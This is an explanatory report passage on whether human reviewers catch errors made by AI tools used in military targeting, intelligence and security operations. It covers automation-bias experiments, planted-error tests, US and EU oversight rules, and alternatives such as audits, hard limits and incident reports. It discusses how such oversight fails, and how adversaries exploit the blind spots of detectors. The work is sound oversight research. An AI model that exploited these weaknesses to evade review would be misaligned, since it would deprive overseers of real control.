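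However, changing an answer isn't always over-reliance. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing does no worse by following advice that is right half the time. Most participants were also not professional analysts, and the AI was simulated.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the others, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but so may the timing, because the others took the test in 2022, when fewer people had used AI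 tools.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure apparently includes people whose first answer already matched the advice, because the number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. It is therefore weak evidence of distrust.

The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in training. The description had no bearing on whether the advice was right in the experiment, though in real life it would be sensible to trust a tested adviser more. An unfounded claim about testing could therefore influence officers too. The experiment could not show whether they would miss a threat when the machine gave no warning, because nobody could revise an answer without first receiving advice.

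Soldiers can also trust AI too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI system for choosing targets. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that participants were strongly averse to the AI's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This seems to contradict the officers who described approving Lavender's names after a brief look, but those officers also described constant pressure to find more targets, which a replica of the software does not reproduce.

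The choice of participants may explain some of the conflicting results. Among the studies reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Those four all tested experts on the kind of task they normally do, while many of the others paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake.

### Advice from language models

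Few experiments have tested how well intelligence, security or space professionals catch an LLM's errors. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (2025), Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues randomly gave some of their 30 participants a tool that could search and summarise documents. Under time pressure, these participants wrote better assessments than the others, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and the study reported the quality of the analysis, not how many of the tool's errors people noticed.

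Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes an experiment in which people with an LLM were better at routine tasks such as spotting phishing, but sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on harder tasks, such as choosing defences against sophisticated attackers. The hotel and bird experiments suggest a reason, since people were worse at correcting the AI on the task they found harder themselves. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites a study in which security experts usually preferred AI-assisted incident summaries, even though more than half of those summaries needed factual corrections.

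There is more evidence from medicine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to an LLM and 74% for those without it. Access barely helped, even though the LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a later trial in which doctors improved whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but doctors and AI together again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

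Catching errors may be harder still when AI agents carry out a long series of steps. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with several AI agents on three experiments and caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. The person often caught problems that required scientific judgement or a look at the plotted results. These figures exclude errors that neither the person nor the agents noticed, so the person's true share was probably lower.

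LLMs can also give people more information than they can process. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied financial analysts whose data provider had added generative AI. The analysts' reports drew on 26% more sources, but their forecasts became relatively less accurate when they had more information to process. A machine-learning model given the same information showed no such decline, which suggests that the analysts' limited attention caused it.

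*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong AI advice makes people less willing to admit uncertainty, even when they have an incentive to be accurate. The experiment used questions the AI almost always got wrong, so it is unclear how strong the effect is with a more reliable AI. The effect would matter for intelligence analysts, whose readers need to know when the evidence is too weak for a conclusion.

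### Confidence scores, explanations and delays

Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. A related approach shows advice only when the model is confident. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice but led people to miss more of what they were looking for. In counter-terrorism or cybersecurity, the extra misses could outweigh the benefit.

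Explanations help people catch machine errors if they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. A curl maintainer, for example, can check a reported bug quickly if the explanation names the exact lines of code. But in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors an LLM's reasoning did not reduce the harm from its biased answers.

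The 2026 meta-analysis found that people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. This doesn't show that they caught more errors, because people can also improve by accepting good advice more often.

A third approach makes people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, interventions of this kind, called cognitive forcing, reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three versions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also answered before they saw the advice, and some still switched to a wrong answer.

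A person who forms an independent judgement has to do the work anyway. In the university SOC, an analyst would have to spend an average of 16 minutes on an alert before opening the agent's report, so the agent would no longer save time. A quick first guess takes less time but may also be a weaker check.

Making people wait before they see the advice takes less time per case, but a 30-second delay on 3,000 alerts a day would still add up to 25 hours. The benefit is uncertain. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) compared an AI that gave instant advice with one that gave delayed advice, but the delayed AI was also more accurate, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from waiting.

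### Training and planted errors

Training professionals to recognize typical machine failures has had some success. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) showed 32 US intelligence analysts real and AI-generated photographs before and after a 30-minute lesson on signs such as malformed hands, impossible shadows and garbled text. Half the analysts saw one set of pictures first and half saw the other, so the researchers could compare trained and untrained people on the same pictures. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4 points).

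The analysts improved mainly by mistaking fewer real photographs for fakes. This matters because earlier training had sometimes just made people more suspicious. Kamali and colleagues cite a study in which training improved the detection of fake faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered accuracy on real ones by 5. If 100 of 10,000 pictures were fake, people with that training would catch about 20 more fakes but wrongly reject about 495 more real photographs. The analysts took their second test straight after the lesson, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. It also doesn't show whether the benefit extends to newer image generators.

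Planting errors shows how much people rely on a machine. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was always right for the first ten, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
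|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists wrongly rated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. They could have rated most mammograms correctly without advice, so the wrong suggestions probably misled them. The study measured the effect of wrong advice and did not test whether regularly planting errors makes people more careful. Frequent errors alone evidently did not make these radiologists wary, so an organisation that plants errors should also tell reviewers which ones they missed.

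### The better the machine, the harder its errors are to catch

Reviewers looking for a machine's errors face the same base-rate problem as detectors looking for threats. Suppose an analyst reviews 50 yes-or-no answers a day and catches half of the AI's errors. The last column gives the largest share of correct answers the analyst can wrongly reject before the review lowers accuracy.

| AI answers that are wrong | How often the analyst sees an error | Correct answers the analyst can reject |
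|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5 times a day | 1 in 18 |
| 1 in 100 | Every 2 days | 1 in 198 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Every 20 days | 1 in 1,998 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Every 200 days | 1 in 19,998 |

As the AI improves, the analyst gets less practice at recognising its errors and has to be more selective about overruling it. The last column assumes that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. If it is 100 times as bad, the analyst in the third row can reject about 1 in 20 correct answers before the review does more harm than good.

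Human reviewers can replace an AI's correct answers with wrong ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments of lung tissue with an AI's help. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of them (2.3%). The published counts imply that the pathologists reached the right diagnosis 4,804 times, compared with 5,144 for the AI, so they must have given a wrong diagnosis at least 340 times when the AI's was right.

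Reliable machines also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues quote a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An analyst who has just approved 999 correct answers has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

Planted errors could give the analyst the missing practice at catching mistakes. One for every 50 real answers would give the analyst an error to find every day and add about 2% more work. Like the planted attacks in a security operations center (SOC), they would also show how many errors the analyst misses. The software would have to remove every planted answer before anyone acted on it.

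### Letting the machine decide alone

If the machine is better than its reviewers, perhaps it should decide alone. In the hotel experiment, letting it do so would have raised accuracy from 69% to 73%. The argument holds when someone has tested the machine on the same kind of case, conditions have not changed since, and the reviewer has no information that the machine lacks. Mistakes should also do little harm or be easy to reverse. Analysts could then spend their time on other work. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this was only a correlation across experiments.

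A good result on one task doesn't justify using an AI tool without oversight on another. Breaking Defense (2026) reports a US Air Force experiment in which at least one AI tool planned responses to hypothetical battle problems faster and with fewer errors than military personnel. Tools from half a dozen companies took part, so the best result may partly reflect chance. Military Strategy Magazine describes experiments with staff officers at the US Army War College that found LLMs could not reliably calculate or reason about geography.

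Kamali and colleagues explain that software for detecting fake images often misses pictures from a new type of generator, and that ordinary compression or cropping makes it less accurate. The vendor's original test results would not show these drops in accuracy.

An adversary can cause a detector to miss a larger share of attacks than it did in testing by choosing which attacks to use. If a detector misses 1% of attacks in a test, an attacker who discovers one of the methods it misses can use that method every time.

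Adding a reviewer doesn't necessarily mean errors get caught, because a false cue can mislead the reviewer too. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, people who received instant advice were right 87% of the time when the advice was correct. When it was deceptive and they had a high workload, their accuracy fell to 50%. Simulated groups of eight reached 99% accuracy with correct advice but only 74% with deceptive advice, because many members made the same mistake.

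People are more likely to detect deception if they consult evidence that the adversary has not influenced. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped the trains until it had inspected the bridge. The inspection showed the bridge's true condition regardless of how convincing the picture was, but the hoax still delayed 32 services.

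People may also lose the skill they need to take over from a machine. Fortune (2025) reports a study in which doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies found fewer abnormalities after it was taken away. A SOC that lets software close most alerts could therefore have analysts handle some without its help. At 16 minutes each, 20 such alerts a day would take more than five hours, which the SOC should subtract from the time it expects the software to save.

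## Rules on who must check machine output

Most rules on AI in security work require a person to take part in the decision, but few require evidence that this person catches errors. The best-known American rule covers only weapons, and the main European one excludes military use. Software that suggests targets for people to attack can therefore fall outside both.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

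The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase comes from the 2012 version of the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association objected that the revision still did not explain what "appropriate" means.

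There is a reason to leave "appropriate" undefined. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to fire, so the crew can't approve each shot and must decide beforehand when to switch it on. Officers planning a strike on a building days ahead can do much more. But an open standard also makes violations hard to prove. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that a Pentagon official told CNN that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive's wording is weaker than that, because the crew of the ship's gun is only on the loop, watching it without approving each shot, and that can still count as appropriate.

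The directive also covers only weapon systems. It probably doesn't apply to Maven, which suggests and manages targets but does not fire at them, or to a chatbot that drafts intelligence reports. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic noted that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, and that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

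Congress may close part of this gap. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), a defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to systems that influence target development and recommendations to attack. For now, the law of war is the main constraint on such systems. It requires commanders to take all feasible precautions to verify a target, whatever software they use, but what is feasible depends on how much time and staff their own government gives them.

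In October 2024, the Biden administration issued more specific rules in a framework for AI in national security. The framework prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader, a warning the false report about the Chinese ship apparently lacked. It also prohibited using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

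It is unclear whether that framework still applies. GAO, the congressional watchdog, has noted that President Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. The framework accompanied a separate national security memorandum, so rescinding the order did not automatically cancel the framework. But Trump also ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda to decide which to withdraw.

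### A faster strategy and three people to oversee it

In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted a strategy that prioritizes speed and calls for an "AI first" force. The department still uses the term "Responsible AI" for its work to make AI safe and trustworthy. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, Responsible AI under the strategy means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

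A supplier's usage policies limit what customers may do with its product. Anthropic insisted on such limits for its model Claude, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked a full federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to that label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A supplier can refuse a use that no law forbids, but this protects people only while the customer can't get a comparable model elsewhere.

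The Pentagon's AI oversight is short of staff. GAO found that the department's AI office writes the guidance on Responsible AI, while the services and agencies carry it out. In February 2026, officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department. By then, the division responsible for the guidance had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). If all three staff advised on the reported uses full-time, each use would get about 14 hours a year.

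In 2022, the Pentagon set itself 64 tasks to put Responsible AI into practice, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The council in which the services discuss common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four services or agencies told GAO that collaboration would have eased difficulties they ran into during that gap.

GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI project each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, and four reported that their project's requirements did not match the department's principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, which is not necessarily worse than identifying none, because the other four may not have looked hard enough.

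Ten projects out of 378 can't represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from June to August 2025, so the answers can't show what the January strategy changed. GAO recommended giving the council a charter and dealing with the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts while the AI office was being restructured.

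These findings concern institutions and do not show whether reviewers catch errors. With three people, the office is unlikely to find out which reviews work, though even a fully staffed office could write guidance that nobody tests.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out what a reviewer must be able to do with "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of AI in policing and border control. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

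These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them until December 2027 for uses such as policing and border control, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, for example when a camera picks a face out of a crowd and software matches it to a watch list. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones:

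| Review | False matches confirmed, per 1,000 | True matches confirmed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 100 | 900 |
| Two people, independent errors | 10 | 810 |
| Two people, when 5% of false matches fool everyone | about 53 | at least 810 |

As with the reviews of the Minab target, a second reviewer does little to catch mistakes that everyone would make, such as mistaking a close lookalike in a blurred picture for the person on the list. The second reviewer also rejects some true matches that the first had confirmed, so reviewers may miss someone on the list who is planning an attack.

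National or EU lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there. These are the uses in which a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency in an EU country can therefore use a face-matching system solely for national security without following the human oversight rules in Article 14, while a police force using the same software for ordinary crime is covered. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include sorting security alerts or steering satellites. The Act may only partly cover air passenger screening, because its definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people. Officers must still review each match from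 this screening under the passenger data directive, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in 2022.

### The dispute over the approval button

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. According to Military Times, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine's recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that the faster a strike is prepared, the harder it is to establish afterwards whether anyone really exercised judgement.

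The Pentagon says that humans make the decisions and that it follows the law. Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions." The department also says that the operator of any AI tool and the chain of command are responsible for using it lawfully. This gives officers a reason to look for mistakes, since they will have to answer for them and cannot blame the software.

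Hegseth's statement identifies who is responsible, but Mysyshyn was asking whether that person could have found the error. An officer who approves a strike on a school legally makes the decision, even if everything on the screen describes a barracks. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an investigation would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. If it was, the officer may have done nothing wrong, and punishing that officer would not prevent another mistake.

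The commission opened the hearing with a case from Iraq in which a soldier could see the face of a possible target, which an officer approving a list of coordinates cannot do. In 2004, an American squad leader in Kirkuk came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding.

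Some witnesses disagreed about what to regulate. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, thought the degree of autonomy mattered less than how a system fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment warned against blaming AI for every problem, because it can also verify intelligence and detect changes in images. He wanted the Pentagon to review strikes and measure how often AI-assisted systems identified the intended target. Such data would help settle the dispute, since both sides now argue mostly from principle and a few leaked cases. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch pointed out that information about military AI often comes from reporters and whistleblowers instead of the government.

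### Four conditions for an effective check

Mysyshyn's objection can be turned into a test. A person's review can stop errors only if the reviewer has enough time, access to the evidence, the competence to judge it, and the authority to refuse. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for missing another. An expert with a whole day but no source documents can't discover that a source is wrong, and a reviewer who discovers the error but lacks the authority to stop the operation can't keep it from being acted on.

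**Time** is the easiest to check. If 1,000 items need 30 minutes each, the review takes 500 hours. Twenty reviewers would need 25 hours each, or just over three working days, which is manageable if the list can wait until the end of the week. But a retired head of US Central Command told an audience in April that his staff had built a system able to attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. At 1,000 targets a day, the same review would take 63 people working eight hours each day.

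With only 20 reviewers, commanders must either attack no more than 320 targets a day or accept reviews of under ten minutes. A rule that sets a minimum time per target without adding staff therefore also limits the number of targets. If five specialists each need half an hour per target, the command needs 313 people instead of the 63 it would need with one reviewer per target.

**Access to the evidence** means reviewers can open the image, intercept or record behind a recommendation, see how old it is, and consult a source the machine did not use. Secrecy and trade secrets both limit this access. According to Bot Mutiny, one Air Force respondent to GAO's survey complained that companies provided too little information about the data or algorithms in their proprietary models, and a Marine Corps respondent reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified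 systems.

**Competence** requires understanding both the subject and the machine. A lawyer may know the law of war without knowing that a small change in a model's input can greatly change its output, a weakness Chapa described at the hearing. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that service members need to recognise when they should not leave a decision to a machine.

Reviewers need the **authority to refuse** in practice as well as on paper. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of an American missile attack to be false and did not pass it up the chain of command. He took a serious personal risk, and an organisation can't rely on finding someone who will do the same. It needs to make refusal routine, for example by counting refusals and following up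 with reviewers who have none. If reviewers must explain every refusal in writing but can approve with one click, the procedure pushes them towards approval.

Current rules cover these conditions unevenly:

| Condition | Directive 3000.09 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, though overseers must have "necessary support" |
| Evidence | Operators must be able to understand the controls and the system's status | Overseers must be able to interpret the output |
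| Competence | Trained operators | Competent and trained overseers |
| Authority | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Overseers may disregard, reverse or stop |

Neither rule sets a minimum review time or requires the reviewer to have a source independent of the machine. Lawmakers could hardly set one minimum for every use, but they could require each organisation to state how long a proper review takes and to employ enough people to do it.

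### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He found that they assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the research suggests that people mostly can't. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can introduce software that would be unacceptable on its own by having an official sign the result. In his view, that official then takes the blame when something goes wrong, instead of those who bought or built the system.

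The experiments in the previous section only partly support the first half of his argument. People often failed to correct a machine that was better than they were, but they did well when they were better at the task, as with the pictures of birds. It is harder to show that a rule has led an agency to adopt a bad system, because nobody can observe what the agency would have done without the rule. But it is plausible, since organisations routinely cite the person in the loop when they defend such systems.

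One reply is that rules can require proof that oversight works, and Green himself proposes something close to this. Agencies would have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that the planned oversight is effective, and the public could review both before the system was used.

Such proof could come from planted errors. A regulator might require reviewers to catch at least 80% of them at their normal workload. A test with 100 planted errors would give a rough answer, but reviewers would need to catch about 88, because those whose true rate is below 80% could get a lower score by luck. If they failed, the agency would have to hire more people, slow down, or stop counting the review as a safeguard when it sets the system's threshold.

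Agencies could still game the test by planting errors that are easy to spot, so someone else should choose them. That is difficult with classified systems, though an inspector general with the right clearance could do it. A review can also pass the test while the system remains unjust, which is a harder problem. Mysyshyn told the hearing that AI would not correct a system built on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target. Reviewers who share that assumption would catch every case where the system departed from it, but would also approve every person wrongly targeted because of it. This is why Green wants agencies to justify the algorithm before they discuss who oversees it.

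### Approval, veto, audits, limits and incident reports

A person approving each item is only one way to control a machine. Each of the alternatives catches different errors.

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it tends to let through |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | False alarms, if the reviewer has other evidence | Threats the machine never flagged |
| Veto during action | Visible mistakes that unfold slowly | Fast actions, and mistakes that look normal |
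| Sampling audit | Common errors, including misses if auditors also sample unflagged items | Rare errors |
| Hard limit | Any action of a forbidden kind, whatever caused it | Mistakes within the limit |
| Incident report | Harm that someone notices and reports | Harm nobody connects with the system |

How well a person can use a veto depends on how many systems they supervise. If an operator supervises 20 systems and each makes a decision every ten minutes, that is 120 decisions an hour, or 30 seconds for each. Adding systems shortens that time without changing the operator's formal authority to intervene.

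An audit of 50 targets from a list of 1,000 would find at least one wrong target about 99% of the time if 100 were wrong, but only about 40% of the time if ten were. Audits are therefore good at detecting an unreliable list but poor at finding a single wrong target, such as a school. Audits of strike targets have to finish before the attack, because errors found afterwards can only help improve later lists.

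Hard limits don't depend on anyone's attention. Targeting software could block strikes on any fixed target whose latest image is more than 30 days old until someone supplies a newer image. The images used for the Minab strike were reportedly seven years old, so this limit would have blocked the strike until someone updated them. It would not have ensured that anyone noticed the playground in the new image. Limits also need exceptions for emergencies, and they stop protecting anyone if commanders use those exceptions every day.

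Incident reports can reveal errors that every earlier check missed, but only after the harm or a near miss. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The Pentagon must report civilian casualties to Congress each year but need not specify whether AI contributed. Klasing proposed adding this information, which would require commands to record which strikes used AI. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general found that funding for the department's civilian-harm data platform had ended. Incident reports would also need to cover near misses, such as the planned boarding of the Chinese ship, because they reveal the same weaknesses without the deaths.

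Hudson would go further and tie reports to a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the AI system in comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approval process. He borrows the idea from software engineering, where some teams stop releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level.

The main argument against the rule is that it could take away a tool in the middle of a war, even for uses that protect people, such as missile defence. Limiting the suspension to comparable missions partly answers this, and staff could still plan strikes without the system, though more slowly. The harder question is who decides whether the evidence is credible. In September, the US government had still not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab strike, so a rule that depended on its acceptance would have suspended nothing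 for at least six months.
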